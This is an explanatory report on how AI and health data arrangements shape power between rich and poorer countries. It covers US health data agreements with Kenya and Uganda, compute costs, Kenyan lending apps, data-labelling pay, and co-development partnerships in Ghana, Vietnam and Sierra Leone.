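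The same distinction affects how useful the data are for AI. Monthly totals of malaria cases can train a model to forecast outbreaks or demand for drugs, but training one to read X-rays or diagnose a child's fever takes thousands of individual records. The fear that African patients are supplying American companies with training data therefore depends on whether anyone can access the individual records behind the totals.

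Uganda's agreement makes this fear more plausible. The text, which ProPublica obtained, gives the US government and its contractors direct access for seven years to nine data systems, including one that manages individual patients' electronic records. The agreement calls for aggregated data and permits the sharing of sensitive personal data only if the patients consent, there is an international health emergency, and no other method would be fast and accurate enough. These conditions are strict, but if a contractor's login can open more than the agreement allows, patients' privacy depends on how well Uganda's administrators set up the account and monitor its use.

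The State Department told ProPublica that it receives no personally identifiable information and that countries have shared the same kinds of data for years. That may be true, but the access is new, because PEPFAR, the main American HIV programme, used to keep anonymised data in its own systems, separate from governments' health records. Stephanie Psaki, who coordinated global health security under President Biden, said the United States would never agree to such terms if another country proposed them.

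### Ownership without control

Kenya's health data agreement with the US contains real protections. Maleche, Sekalala and Wafula (2025) list them in *Health Data Protection and Governance under the Kenya–US Health Agreement* and argue that Kenya would have trouble enforcing them. Two of the three work at KELIN, a Kenyan legal organisation that campaigns on HIV and human rights. The legal scholar Shirley Genga is more favourable in JURIST's *Kenya’s Health Data Deal With the US* (2026). She calls the supremacy of Kenyan law a win for Kenya but thinks the agreement neglects AI.

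| Subject | What the agreement provides | What critics think is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Kenya keeps sole ownership of the data | A way to make the US delete copies or keep them out of other datasets |
| Purpose | The US may use the data only for the activities in the framework | A way to check, since these activities range from analytics to emergency response |
| Identity | Kenya withholds individual data "to the maximum extent practical" | Any rule about using AI to work out who someone is |
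| Law | Kenyan law prevails in a conflict | Any Kenyan law on new datasets that AI derives from the shared ones |
| Upkeep | Kenya maintains the data's quality and security | Comparable duties for the US |

The gap over derived data matters most for AI, because a company can delete a dataset and keep a model trained on it. Kenya would still own the original records, but the agreement does not settle who would own the model. This remains a risk, as nobody has shown that an American company trained a model on data from these agreements. *Ethical issues raised by artificial intelligence and big data in population health* (Couture, Roy and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 243 articles and found the same worry about data from poorer countries. It describes that literature as mostly speculative about health benefits too.

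Kenya would also gain a good deal. The United States promised $1.6 billion over five years, and planned to pay for 28,668 health workers in 2026. The total included $175 million for data systems, which would help Kenya extend TaifaCare from 2,000 clinics and hospitals in 2026 to 8,000 in 2028, and add AI that detects outbreaks and advises clinicians. The two governments also planned for Kenya's Digital Health Agency to take over data systems that the United States had been running. This would give Kenyan engineers more control over the country's records than they had under the old aid programme.

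But the benefits shrink over time. American spending on drugs, tests and similar supplies would fall from $94.8 million in 2026 to $15 million in 2030 and then stop. Kenya would have to pay for any software licences, cloud computing and replacement hardware that the US did not cover. American access to the data would outlast most of the money, though People Daily reports that Kenya could restrict it if the US cut its funding.

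### The Kenyan court case

Kenyan senator Okiya Omtatah and a consumers' federation challenged the deal in court within days of its signing. They argued that it gave foreigners broad access to sensitive data and that the government had not consulted the public or parliament. The government replied that it must provide the highest attainable standard of health and cannot do so alone. The High Court suspended the deal in December 2025.

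In October 2026 the Court of Appeal lifted the suspension. The judges reasoned that people who depended on the deal for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria treatment could suffer irreversible harm while the case continued, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). They accepted this urgent argument for access although they had not yet decided whether the deal was lawful.

On December 8, 2026 the High Court struck down both the framework and the data-sharing agreement. Justice Patricia Nyaundi held that the government could not bind Kenyans to such a deal without meaningful public participation, according to a notice by KELIN (2026). She refused a request from the attorney general and the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner to delay the ruling's effect for 30 days. The commissioner's request is a little awkward for the government, which had presented the regulator as a check on American access.

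According to KELIN, the ruling rests on how the government made the agreement, so it doesn't establish that the terms were exploitative, and the government might be able to sign a similar agreement after consulting the public. But the ruling shows that people in an importing country can stop a data transfer that their own government wanted. Kenya has the courts, data protection law and activists to do this, while Liberia, which has also signed a health agreement, has no national data privacy law.

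### What governments gained by refusing

The terms also varied with how hard governments bargained. In its template, the US asked for 25 years of login access to national health data systems (Bass, *US Demands Log-In Credentials for Other Countries' Health Data Systems*). Kenya and Uganda agreed to seven years.

| Country | What happened |
|---|---|
| Uganda | Accepted access to nine systems for up to $1.7 billion |
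| Kenya | Accepted data sharing but signed no agreement on specimens |
| Zambia | Held out for months, then signed without the clauses on specimens and patient data |
| Zimbabwe | Rejected $367 million |
| Ghana | Talks stalled over sensitive data |

Zambia did best, securing about 50% more money in exchange for much less data. A leaked draft offered it $1.012 billion for ten years of data and 25 years of information on germs that could cause a pandemic (Health Policy Watch, *Zambia and Zimbabwe back away from prescriptive US health deals*). Under the final deal of October 2026, the United States will provide $1.52 billion (Zimba, 2026, *US, Zambia sign $2.49B health financing pact*). Zambia will still share the data needed to monitor the programmes the money funds (Al Mouahidi, 2026, *Zambia secures $1.5bn US health funding after revising data-sharing terms*).

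Other countries may not be able to copy this. Zambia is Africa's second-largest copper producer and will negotiate over minerals separately. MyJoyOnline reports that when Zimbabwe refused, the American ambassador announced that the United States would wind down its health assistance there. Frank Ssekamwa, a Ugandan digital rights lawyer, told ProPublica that his country had to choose between accepting exploitation and letting people die, and called this "the essence of digital colonialism".

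The terms for sharing specimens look even less equal. ProPublica examined six agreements under which countries send specimens that could help companies develop vaccines and drugs. In five, the supplying country would get access to a resulting product only after the United States had met its own needs. Only Nigeria secured a promise of priority access and donations. A government can thus give up something valuable and receive no firm share of what others make from it, which is close to what economists call unequal exchange.

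A country that signs and agrees to share data to keep its American aid can still lose much of that aid. Public Citizen calculates that planned American funding for 18 of the signatories would fall 59% from earlier levels by 2030.

### Where the data centres are

Training large models takes computing power as well as data, and ownership of computing power is far more concentrated. The New York Times reported in June 2025, using data from University of Oxford researchers, that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI. American and Chinese companies ran more than 90% of the AI data centres that other organisations could use, and Africa and South America had hardly any. Companies have built many more since then, so the number of countries has probably risen, but a new data centre in Nairobi or São Paulo does little to make ownership less concentrated if Microsoft or Huawei runs it.

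Price is a larger obstacle than distance to renting computing power abroad. A researcher in Kampala can rent a chip in Ireland over the internet, and a delay of a fraction of a second does not matter when training takes days. But if a university rents eight high-end AI chips at $3 an hour each and runs them for 30 days, the bill is $17,280 (8 × $3 × 720 hours). That is nearly four years of the average person's income in a country at the top of the World Bank's lower-middle-income group, and almost fifteen years in one at the bottom.

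Cloud companies also tend to set their prices in dollars. Between mid-2023 and late 2024, the Nigerian naira fell from about 460 per dollar to more than 1,500. A laboratory in Lagos with a budget fixed in naira could then rent less than a third as much computing, while the price for an American laboratory had not changed.

Many useful projects need much less computing power. Adapting a small existing model may take one chip for a day, or $72 at the same price. High costs therefore prevent most universities in poorer countries from building large general models, but not from adapting existing ones. As a result, foreign companies decide what the general models can do, and local researchers work within those limits.

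### How a foreign supplier can cut off a model

When a clinic uses a model such as GPT-4o, its computers send each request to the supplier's servers along with a key that identifies the account. The supplier can end the clinic's access remotely by refusing the key, blocking requests from the whole country or retiring that version of the model. A clinic that has downloaded an open-weight model does not face this risk.

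Governments can force a supplier to cut off a customer. In July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Microsoft then cut off the company's email and other services, though Nayara had paid for them and India had imposed no sanctions. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. The case involved office software, but a supplier could cut off access to an AI model in the same way. Nayara could afford good lawyers, but a district hospital usually cannot.

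In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced AI models, which returned on July 1, according to Lawfare's analysis of American AI licensing. A developer in Nairobi whose service used either model would have had to switch or wait almost three weeks. It is unclear how many users in poorer countries relied on these models. Many were probably unaffected, since the newest models tend to be the most expensive and the clinics in the Nairobi trial used an older one from another company. Still, the order shows that a clinic can lose a model because of a decision in which neither it nor its government had a say.

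### One loan from a Kenyan lending app

Income is easier to trace with lending apps. Tala and Branch, both based in California, are among the foreign companies that lend to Kenyans through phone apps. The example below uses invented but realistic figures.

A market trader in Nairobi wants to borrow 10,000 shillings (about $77) for a month to buy stock. She installs an app and gives it permission to read some of the data on her phone. This data can include text messages, which in Kenya contain receipts from the mobile money service M-Pesa and so give a fair picture of what she earns and spends. The app uses them to calculate figures such as her average balance and how regularly money comes in. A model that the company trained on earlier borrowers estimates the chance that she will not repay. If that chance is low enough, she receives the money within minutes.

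She pays a fee of 15%, or 1,500 shillings, roughly what some of these apps have charged for a month. That is equivalent to 180% a year. Suppose each loan also costs the company 300 shillings in transfer charges, salaries, servers and interest on its own borrowing, and that people who default repay nothing. If *d* is the share of borrowers who default, the average profit per loan in shillings is

(1 − *d*) × 1,500 − *d* × 10,000 − 300

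| Borrowers who default | Fees collected per loan | Money lost to default | Other costs | Profit per loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,425 | 500 | 300 | 625 |
| 10% | 1,350 | 1,000 | 300 | 50 |
| 12% | 1,320 | 1,200 | 300 | −180 |

The lender breaks even at a default rate of about 10.4%, so a model that cuts defaults from 10% to 5% raises its profit more than twelvefold. This makes borrowers' data worth a lot to the lender. A borrower's record helps improve the model whether or not she repays. The gain goes to the lender's owners unless competition or a regulator pushes down the fee.

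Some of the trader's loan fee stays in Kenya. The transfer charges go to the phone company, some of the salaries go to Kenyan staff, and Kenya can tax the profit. At a default rate of 5%, foreign owners could take out at most 625 shillings, about 6% of the 10,000-shilling loan. If they lent the same 10,000 shillings every month, they could earn up to 7,500 in a year. A Kenyan owner could charge the same fee. More of the profit might then stay in the country, but the trader would be no better off.

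Whether the loan was worth it depends on what she would have done without it. A 2021 study by Suri, Bharadwaj and Jack compared people just above and just below the credit score needed to borrow from M-Shwari, a loan service run by a Kenyan bank and the phone company Safaricom. Households that could borrow were 6.3 percentage points less likely to skip expenses such as school fees or medicine after a sudden setback. M-Shwari long charged 7.5% for a month, half the fee in the example, so a more expensive loan might do less good. In a survey published in 2018 by CGAP, a research group on financial services for poor people, about half of Kenya's digital borrowers had paid late at some point and 12% had defaulted.

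The trader's friends may also suffer. Some apps copied borrowers' contact lists and, when a payment was late, messaged relatives and colleagues who had never agreed to anything. In 2023 Kenya's data protection commissioner fined one lender, Mulla Pride, nearly three million shillings for such practices, and Google barred lending apps in its store from reading contacts and photos. Regulation therefore reduced one of the worst abuses without driving out foreign lenders or ending the loans.

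### Pay for labelling data

Workers in poorer countries also label data for AI companies, which often hire them through contractors. In the best-known case, Sama, an American company with offices in Nairobi, labelled violent and sexual text for OpenAI in 2021 and 2022 to train a filter to recognise it.

The journalist Billy Perrigo reported in TIME in January 2023 that OpenAI's contracts paid Sama $12.50 an hour, while the workers took home between $1.32 and $2, or 11% to 16% of that. Sama replied that the $12.50 also covered its buildings, managers and benefits. The legal minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour at the time, so the pay was ordinary for the city, but the work involved reading descriptions of child abuse, torture and suicide for hours. Some workers told TIME that it had scarred them and that the counselling was inadequate.

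The case for these jobs depends on what people would otherwise earn. Economists at MIT ran a randomised trial with Sama in Nairobi that gave some applicants training and a job referral. A few years later, these applicants earned more and were less often unemployed than applicants who had received neither. This is better evidence than a comparison with American wages, since few of the applicants could have taken an American job. But the trial began before Sama's work for OpenAI, so it provides little evidence about the harm from reading abusive text.

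Sama ended the OpenAI contract months early, in February 2022. Some workers moved to lower-paid projects, and others lost their jobs. Both the work and its loss harmed them, which is a good reason to demand counselling, shorter shifts and higher pay before calling for companies to leave. OpenAI could probably have afforded these changes. Doubling the top wage of $2 would have raised the hourly price OpenAI paid from $12.50 to $14.50 (16%), if Sama's other costs and profit had stayed the same. But a client might move the work to a cheaper country, so labellers in Kenya gain more from higher standards if those in India and the Philippines get them too.

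### Whether imports crowd out local software

Birhane writes that Nigeria imports 90% of the software it uses, and presents this as evidence that foreign products hold back local ones. The figure is hard to check because she does not say whether it measures money spent, programs installed or the number of users, which could give very different results. Spending could understate dependence on foreign software, since a Nigerian bank may rely heavily on a foreign program that is free.

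Even if the 90% figure is accurate, it does not show that imports are crowding out local products. Suppose Nigerians spend $100 million a year on software, $10 million of it on local products. Ten years later they spend $300 million, $30 million of it on local products. Local firms have tripled their sales, and imports still make up 90% of the market. To show crowding out, a critic would need evidence that local firms would have sold more without the foreign products.

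Some local firms have grown by using imported technology. Paystack, a Nigerian company founded in 2015, helps local businesses take payments through international card networks. Its success led Stripe, an American-Irish payments company, to buy it in 2020 for more than $200 million. Nigerian founders and staff gained from the sale, but later profits belong to a foreign owner, so the success of a local product can also lead to income leaving the country.

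China is the strongest counterexample. Its government blocked Google and Facebook, and Chinese companies grew into large rivals that now export AI. But China had more than a billion potential customers and many engineers. If Ghana, with about 35 million people, blocked the same companies, it could end up with worse services and no Ghanaian replacement.

The most direct evidence of crowding out comes from language technology. Lesan is a start-up that translates languages of Ethiopia and Eritrea, including Amharic and Tigrinya. In July 2022 Meta announced a single model that could translate 200 languages, 55 of them African. Lesan co-founder Asmelash Teka Hadgu and his colleagues Paul Azunre and Timnit Gebru wrote in *Combating Harmful Hype in Natural Language Processing* (2023) that potential backers took this to mean Meta had solved the problem and small African companies no longer had a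 purpose. This is one industry, and the account comes from people who compete with Meta. But it suggests that a local company can lose funding because of a foreign competitor before any customer has compared their translations.

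## What local partnership and co-development change

Lesan competes with foreign developers, but many hospitals, universities and ministries in poorer countries work with them. The word "partner" doesn't reliably indicate who is in charge, because it can describe a hospital that sends scans to Boston or a ministry that owns the finished software.

### Four roles for a local institution

Suppose the company that built the mammogram reader wants to work with a teaching hospital in Kumasi. The hospital could be a data source, supplying images for the company to train on; a test site, where the company tries out a finished model; a joint researcher, whose staff help design the model and analyse the results; or a joint owner, with the power to change or stop the project. The table gives a typical arrangement for each role, though contracts vary.

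| Local role | Who sets the problem | Who holds the budget | Who signs the papers | Who owns the model | Who maintains it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of data | Foreign developer | Foreign developer | Foreign team, sometimes with local doctors in the middle of the list | Foreign developer | Foreign developer, if anyone |
| Test site | Foreign developer | Foreign developer, which may pay a fee | Foreign team, with some local co-authors | Foreign developer | Foreign developer, using local reports of faults |
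| Joint researcher | Both, within the funder's topic | Usually the foreign university, which passes some of it on | Both | Often unclear | Both, until the grant ends |
| Joint owner | Both, and either can refuse | Both, each with its own share | Both | Both | Local staff, with outside help if they want it |

The differences matter most when the partners disagree. Suppose doctors in Kumasi realise after six months that a mammogram reader would help few of their patients, because most had noticed a lump long before they came. If the hospital only supplies data, nobody asks its doctors. Doctors at a test site can report the problem, but the company may ignore them. Joint researchers can argue for a different target, but if a foundation in London has paid for a mammogram model, they need its approval. A joint owner can withhold its images and refuse to install the tool until the project changes.

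*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) describes a project in which African hospitals only supplied data. Researchers in Barcelona trained a model on Spanish ultrasound images, checked it on Danish ones and developed a way to adapt it to new hospitals. Hospitals in Egypt, Uganda, Ghana, Malawi and Algeria supplied images of 120 patients in total. Ten people at African institutions became co-authors for collecting the images, but the paper records no African role in the design, training or analysis. After the researchers adapted the model with images from a few local patients, its AUROC in Africa was above 0.98. The test was small, but it suggests that a model can be very accurate for African patients even if African institutions have no control over it.

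The same paper describes a different arrangement at Lelapa AI, a South African company. Lelapa defined the problem, prepared text in five languages, trained a small language model called InkubaLM and kept ownership of it. Foreign partners gave research support, and Lelapa still depended on an outside provider for computing.

### The argument for co-development

Co-development means building a tool jointly with the people and institutions that will use it, starting with the choice of problem. Mohamed and colleagues recommend it as one strategy among several. They blame the failure of many development projects on paternalism, too much faith in technology and "predatory inclusion", which brings people into a system on terms that harm them. They want communities to own the systems they use and to be able to contest, correct and reverse them.

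They also think developers should learn from the people their systems affect. Their example is a program that scored online comments for toxicity and improved after users exposed its faults. But someone else had already chosen the program's purpose, so the example supports listening to users more than it supports sharing ownership with them.

In *The Case for Globalizing Fairness*, Asiedu and colleagues advise developers of health AI for Africa to choose problems together with the communities affected, because outside priorities can determine which diseases researchers study and therefore which data exist. They also advise developers to define fairness to suit local laws and beliefs, and to expect some distrust of technology that comes from former colonial powers. They warn that a pretrained model that is fair to different groups of Western patients may not stay fair after further training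 on African data. For example, a skin disease can look different on dark skin.

A Kenyan policy expert told Asiedu and colleagues that if developers keep bypassing health ministries, "ownership will not be there", and recommended building tools from scratch with the communities concerned. A Nigerian public health expert was more pessimistic and saw no benefit without dismantling the present systems of data and prediction. The researchers did not test whether projects that follow their advice produce better tools. They also say that reducing unfairness in health starts with access to basic care, which software design cannot provide.

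Local knowledge and local power are separate reasons for co-development. A nurse in Kumasi knows how far her patients travel, and an engineer in California can learn this by asking her. Giving her institution power over the project means letting it overrule the engineer even when the engineer has listened carefully and still disagrees.

### What experts and the public want from health AI

In *Nteasee* (Twi for "to understand"), Asiedu, Kauer and colleagues (2025) asked Africans what they want from AI in health care. They interviewed 50 experts in 17 countries for up to two hours each. To gauge public opinion, they used the survey of 672 educated English speakers that also asked about colonialism. Google paid for the study, and everyone who wrote it works or has worked there.

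The public was enthusiastic about AI. About three-quarters said they would likely trust a health intervention that used it, and 98% expected it to bring their country some benefit. But 47% were at least moderately concerned about its use in health, and 66% thought it would empower rich countries at Africa's expense. Only 33% would definitely still use a tool known to be less accurate for some group of people.

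The survey included a small experiment comparing reactions to foreign and local developers. Respondents read about an organisation that was collecting data in their country to build AI tools. A random half were told it was an international organisation called HealthMax, and the rest that it was a local one called HealthMax Afrique. Positive ratings were about 5% higher on average for the local organisation. In the international group, 56% were worried about privacy, compared with 46% in the local group. Ratings for colonialism and exploitation did not differ significantly.

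Google would benefit from a finding that Africans accept foreign developers, though random assignment makes the result harder to bias. The greater weakness is that the two organisations differed only in their name and where they were based. The experiment therefore measured the effect of a local label, and people might respond quite differently to a hospital that could show them it owned the model and had the power to stop the project.

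The experts were more cautious. They wanted communities to help define problems and data to stay on African servers. They also wanted developers to make long-term commitments and prove that their tools are accurate before using them. Some hoped that AI would take over repetitive paperwork.

The researchers also asked clinicians about a hypothetical foreign tool with three known weaknesses. Nine were most concerned that it performed worse for African-Americans, whom they considered similar to their own patients. Four were most concerned that it needed past health records, which many clinics keep only on paper. Most would have used the tool cautiously. A doctor in Mauritius said all the software and devices there came from the United States or Europe anyway. These clinicians mainly wanted evidence about patients like theirs, which a foreign company could provide without giving up any ownership.

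### Inclusion and redistribution

*The Limits of Global Inclusion in AI Development* argues that bringing more people into AI work does not redistribute power over it. If a company hires another thousand Kenyans to label images, more Kenyans take part in AI, but none of them can decide what the images are for. A laboratory in an African city does not necessarily give local people control either. For example, Microsoft recruited the head of its Nairobi laboratory from its research arm in India.

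According to the paper, companies should teach data labellers to develop models and bring local people into senior management. Governments could support a domestic AI industry and limit how much foreign companies profit from it, much as South Korea once replaced imported goods with its own. The paper notes that such policies can fail in countries without enough skilled workers or a capable state. It also quotes Masakhane, a network of researchers on African languages, which rejects "shallow engagement of Africans as only data generators or consumers".

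If a California company hands a model to Ghana's health ministry, it redistributes power to Ghana but not necessarily to patients or nurses. The ministry may be no more willing than the company to hear that it chose the wrong problem. Still, Ghanaians can vote out their government, which gives them some power over the ministry that they don't have over the company.

### How consultation can legitimise a decision

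Suppose the company invites 40 nurses to a workshop only after it has trained its mammogram reader and the ministry has signed the contract. It asks them which languages the alerts should use and how the screen should look, and it follows their advice. Its annual report describes a tool "designed with Ghanaian nurses". When a critic asks why the country is buying mammography software at all, the ministry replies that it consulted the nurses. The workshop may have been sincere, and it probably improved the alerts, but nothing the nurses said could have stopped the purchase. *The Limits of Global Inclusion* uses the term "participation-washing" for treating participation alone as proof that a project is legitimate.

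*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) reviewed 80 projects that involved the people affected by an AI system. All let participants shape the interface. Only eight let them influence the model itself, for example its features or decision threshold, and three involved them from beginning to end. No project let participants reject AI altogether, but this is partly because the review covered only AI projects and so would have missed communities that turned AI down at the start.

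*Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism* (2024) adds that only ten of the 80 projects involved people in setting the system's scope and purpose. It argues that companies have an incentive to keep participation weak, since they gain from wider use of AI and from the appearance of public involvement. Interviews with people who run such projects, reported in *Stakeholder Participation in AI* (2021), suggest a less cynical explanation. Interviewees described limits their organisations had set in advance on who could take part and what was open for discussion. One thought full participation was absurd because anyone who joined in every decision would have no time for the rest of their life.

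Consultation can also raise trust without changing who decides. *The Right to AI* (2025) looks at nine participatory projects and finds that many shared knowledge more than power, though participants reported more trust in the system and a clearer understanding of it. Greater trust is good if the system deserves it, but a company could also use a workshop to win acceptance for a poor tool. Checking whether the first consultation took place before the contract was signed can help show whether participants had a chance to influence the decision.

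### Oxford and the Vietnamese hospitals

The Oxford University Clinical Research Unit (OUCRU) has worked with the Hospital for Tropical Diseases in Ho Chi Minh City since 1991. Its work on AI in critical care has grown over the past decade. *New technologies to improve healthcare in low- and middle-income countries* (2020) describes a meeting OUCRU hosted in the city in September 2019, where local and regional specialists in health care and engineering discussed what new technology could do for critically ill patients.

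The British foundation Wellcome then funded a programme called VITAL. According to OUCRU's *Project Overview*, the hospital and OUCRU worked with three British universities and one each in Switzerland and Australia on sepsis, dengue, tetanus and tuberculous meningitis. The inclusion of tetanus, which is very rare in Britain, suggests that Vietnamese needs shaped the programme. OUCRU also planned to ask policy makers, staff and patients which features mattered most to them.

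When COVID-19 filled the hospital's wards in 2021, the team introduced a wearable device to monitor patients. *Acceptance and User Experiences of a Wearable Device* reports that a company had already chosen the device and connected it to a locally developed platform. Staff could improve how they used the device but had not selected it, so the hospital was closer to a test site than a co-developer.

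The COVID-19 models that did poorly in Vietnam were also built elsewhere, by Yang and colleagues for British hospitals. Some of the blood tests that the original models used were not routine on admission in Vietnam, so the team could use only 14 measurements. The ethics committees of both Vietnamese hospitals approved the use of their data and could have refused. Seven of the 11 authors have Vietnamese names, but the first and last authors work in Oxford's engineering department.

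Vietnamese researchers are more prominent in other papers from the partnership. *Wearable devices for remote monitoring of hospitalized patients with COVID-19 in Vietnam* (Nguyen, Truong and colleagues, 2023) has 25 authors, and most of them, including the first, have Vietnamese names. *Direct Medical Costs of Tetanus, Dengue, and Sepsis Patients* credits 19 people at the hospital as VITAL investigators, along with 32 at OUCRU in Vietnam.

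The newest project, PHENOM.AI, has another award from Wellcome. According to OUCRU's *Using AI to improve pneumonia care in Vietnam* (2026), researchers will train a general model on public and British health data, then adapt it with data from Vietnamese patients. They plan to recruit more than 1,100 people with pneumonia at four hospitals. A director or deputy director leads the work at each hospital. One of them, Nguyễn Lê Như Tùng, appears to have co-written the 2023 paper on wearables, and the project manager is on the earlier list of VITAL investigators. The partnership has evidently kept some experienced Vietnamese staff from one grant to the next.

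The Hospital for Tropical Diseases is therefore a research partner, but there is little sign that it shares ownership. The main funding comes from a British foundation, OUCRU leads the project, and its announcement names no owner for the future model. OUCRU is hard to classify as local or foreign. It is part of a British university, but most of the VITAL investigators there have Vietnamese names. Louise Thwaites, who has led its work on critical-care technology, is an Oxford professor based in Ho Chi Minh City, according to RSTMH's *Dr Louise Thwaites*. A count of authors by address would probably record her as working in Vietnam.

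Access to data is similarly mixed. Outside researchers who want the Vietnamese COVID-19 records must apply to a Vietnam data access committee, but they apply through OUCRU. The hospitals would have more control if their staff held the deciding votes on the committee.

### Medicine supplies in Sierra Leone

Sierra Leone's government ended up owning a model that its National Medical Supplies Agency and health ministry worked on with researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. The model was meant to help the agency divide scarce medicines among the country's clinics without knowing exactly how much each will need. The partnership grew out of an earlier one with Macro-Eyes, an AI company.

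The researchers call their method "decision-aware". In training, the model gives more weight to forecasting errors that would lead to worse decisions about where to send the medicines. An ordinary forecasting model treats an error of ten boxes as equally bad at every clinic, even though it may affect nobody at a clinic with plenty of stock and may leave patients without treatment at one that is about to run out. In 2022 the team reported that an early version of their method, tested on past data from 1,040 clinics and hospitals, could considerably reduce unmet need.

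*Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning* (2026) says that the government later took ownership of the system. Three funds at Wharton paid for the research, so the university controlled the research budget. But the model supports work the agency already does, and the agency's staff can judge whether the model's advice is sensible. As the owner, the government should also be able to change the system or stop using it without Wharton's permission, unless the transfer came with conditions.

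By the end, Sierra Leone's government had more control than a joint owner, but its ability to use that control depends on maintenance. Demand changes when a clinic opens or malaria spreads, so someone has to retrain the model on new records. If only the original researchers know how to do this, the government will own a model that slowly gets worse. The Vietnamese hospital is in nearly the opposite position, since it has experienced research staff but no clear ownership of the models they help build.

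### Evidence that co-development works

When researchers adapted the British COVID-19 models to Vietnam, most of the improvement in accuracy came from local data. But a hospital can supply data without having a say in the project, as the African hospitals did for the model from Barcelona. Better accuracy after local training therefore supports using local data, but is only weak evidence for sharing power.

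Local colleagues can help to find mistakes in the data. Yang and colleagues found a patient in the Vietnamese records with a haemoglobin level of 11 grams per litre, which is barely compatible with life. A level of 11 grams per *decilitre*, ten times as much, would be only slightly low, so someone may have entered the wrong unit. The researchers kept such values to test the models on real records. Many records in Hanoi did not list which COVID-19 test a patient had taken, but the team could use them because infectious disease specialists at the hospital had confirmed the diagnoses.

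The evidence on uptake is mostly indirect. Participants in the projects that *The Right to AI* describes said they trusted the systems more, but this does not show that they used them well. At Penda's clinics in Nairobi, treatment errors fell by much more after local staff began coaching their colleagues, although Penda made several changes at once. A better test, which none of these studies ran, would give some clinics a tool that their staff had helped to design and others an imported tool for the same task, then compare how often clinicians used each and how their patients fared.

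The effect on control is easier to establish, because the evidence is mainly in documents. Sierra Leone's government owns a system that it would otherwise have had to rent or do without, and Lelapa owns InkubaLM. But an institution without engineers or computers may get little use from the rights a contract gives it.

### What it costs

Co-development takes up the time of people who are already scarce. Suppose 12 nurses and doctors in Kumasi spend half a day a month on a project for 18 months. They would give up 108 working days, or about half a year of one person's work, that they could have spent with patients. Asiedu and colleagues paid each expert $100 for an interview. Paying the same for each of the 216 half-days would cost $21,600, about the price of renting eight high-end AI chips for five weeks at $3 an hour each. That is a modest expense for AI research but a large one for a district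 hospital.

Collecting good local data takes more work. PHENOM.AI staff have to take samples within six hours of a patient's arrival and get the blood to a laboratory within two to four hours. Research nurses use up to ten digital applications at once, and each patient requires up to 80 data checks. For 1,100 patients that could mean 88,000 checks, which would occupy one nurse full-time for about four years if each took five minutes. The researchers would need most of this work to get good records even if the Vietnamese hospitals only supplied data. Joint ownership would add the cost of legal advice and of training local staff to maintain the model, and it would slow decisions.

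People who put access first would object that 18 months of meetings keep patients waiting, perhaps for a tool that already exists. A ministry could reasonably import tuberculosis software now and save co-development for problems nobody has solved well, such as predicting which women will not return for biopsy results. Yang and colleagues make the related point that AI can divert resources from more urgent needs such as reliable electricity.

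### What a contract should settle

The experts in *Nteasee* listed good and bad ways to collect health data. The bad ones included token involvement of local researchers, poor pay for data labellers, and models that people cannot use where the data came from. A contract can require partners to avoid most of these practices, and someone outside the partnership should be able to check whether they comply.

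| Subject | What the contract should say | How an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | The local partner approves what the model will predict before training starts | Compare the date of the signed approval with the date of the first trained model |
| Power to stop | The local partner can suspend data transfers or use of the tool at short notice | Ask the partners to suspend one transfer as a trial and time how long it takes |
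| Budget | A fixed share goes directly to the local partner, which decides how to spend it | Compare the funder's grant records with the local partner's accounts |
| Data | The contract lists the permitted uses, the storage sites and every model the foreign partner may train | Inspect access logs and ask for a signed list of those models |
| Ownership | The local partner owns the model or has a permanent licence to use and change it | Run the model on local computers with the internet disconnected |
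| Maintenance | The foreign partner trains local staff, and someone pays for upkeep after the grant ends | Watch local staff retrain and test the model without help |
| Papers | Local researchers join the analysis and see drafts early enough to change them | Read the statement of contributions and interview the people it names |
| Benefit | Places that supplied data get the tool free or at a fixed price | Ask those clinics whether they have it and look at their invoices |

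The data terms are the hardest to check. An inspector can confirm that a file is gone from one server but not that no other copies exist, so a hospital may prefer to keep its images on its own computers and let the foreign partner train the model there. This makes unauthorised copying harder, but the hospital needs suitable computers and someone to run them.

Confidentiality can also prevent outside checks. The Sierra Leone project shared data under a non-disclosure agreement, which may be reasonable for sensitive records. But if such an agreement also covers who owns the model or who can stop the project, the public cannot check those terms. The partners could publish them and keep only the sensitive details secret.

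A funder is probably best placed to enforce the terms of a partnership, because the foreign university or company wants its money. Wellcome or the Gates Foundation could hold back the last part of a grant until the local team had retrained the model on its own and an independent tester had confirmed that it still worked.

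## Building and governing models locally

A funder can enforce good terms only on the projects it pays for. If the American company sells its mammogram reader directly to the hospital in Kumasi, the funder has no grant to withhold. Some critics therefore want developers who live among the people they build for, and laws that bind every supplier, including companies with no interest in partnership.

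Part of the case for local developers is that they know the languages better than foreign companies do. Ògúnrẹ̀mí, Nekoto and Samuel, in *Decolonizing NLP for “Low-resource Languages”*, recall that missionaries who tried to standardise Kiswahili merged several dialects into a language that reflected their own views more than its speakers' habits. The three researchers think foreign companies may repeat this mistake with language software, for instance by mishandling dialects or Yoruba accent marks. They want speakers to own the data and have a say in the design.

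The argument for laws is that some institutions have too little bargaining power to secure protections by contract. A ministry with good lawyers may negotiate the right to audit a model, but a district hospital probably won't get that right unless the law already provides it.

### How African-language projects collect data

Masakhane, the network that objects to Africans serving only as sources of data, works mostly online. Its projects bring native speakers, engineers and people who check data into the same team. For MasakhaNER, they marked the names of people, places and organisations in texts in ten African languages so that models could learn to find them. Even small collections can be useful. Ògúnrẹ̀mí and colleagues note that AfriBERTa, an early language model, was trained on less than a gigabyte of text in languages with little data and did about as well as a model that covered more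 than 100 languages.

Newer models need far more text, and the web has little in African languages. Many AI developers start with Common Crawl, a free archive of the web that recognises only 28 of the continent's more than 2,000 languages. *AfirkaLLM Part 1* (2026), by the Pretoria research group Data Science for Social Impact, puts African languages' share of the archive's pages at 0.057%. Many projects have therefore turned to recording people.

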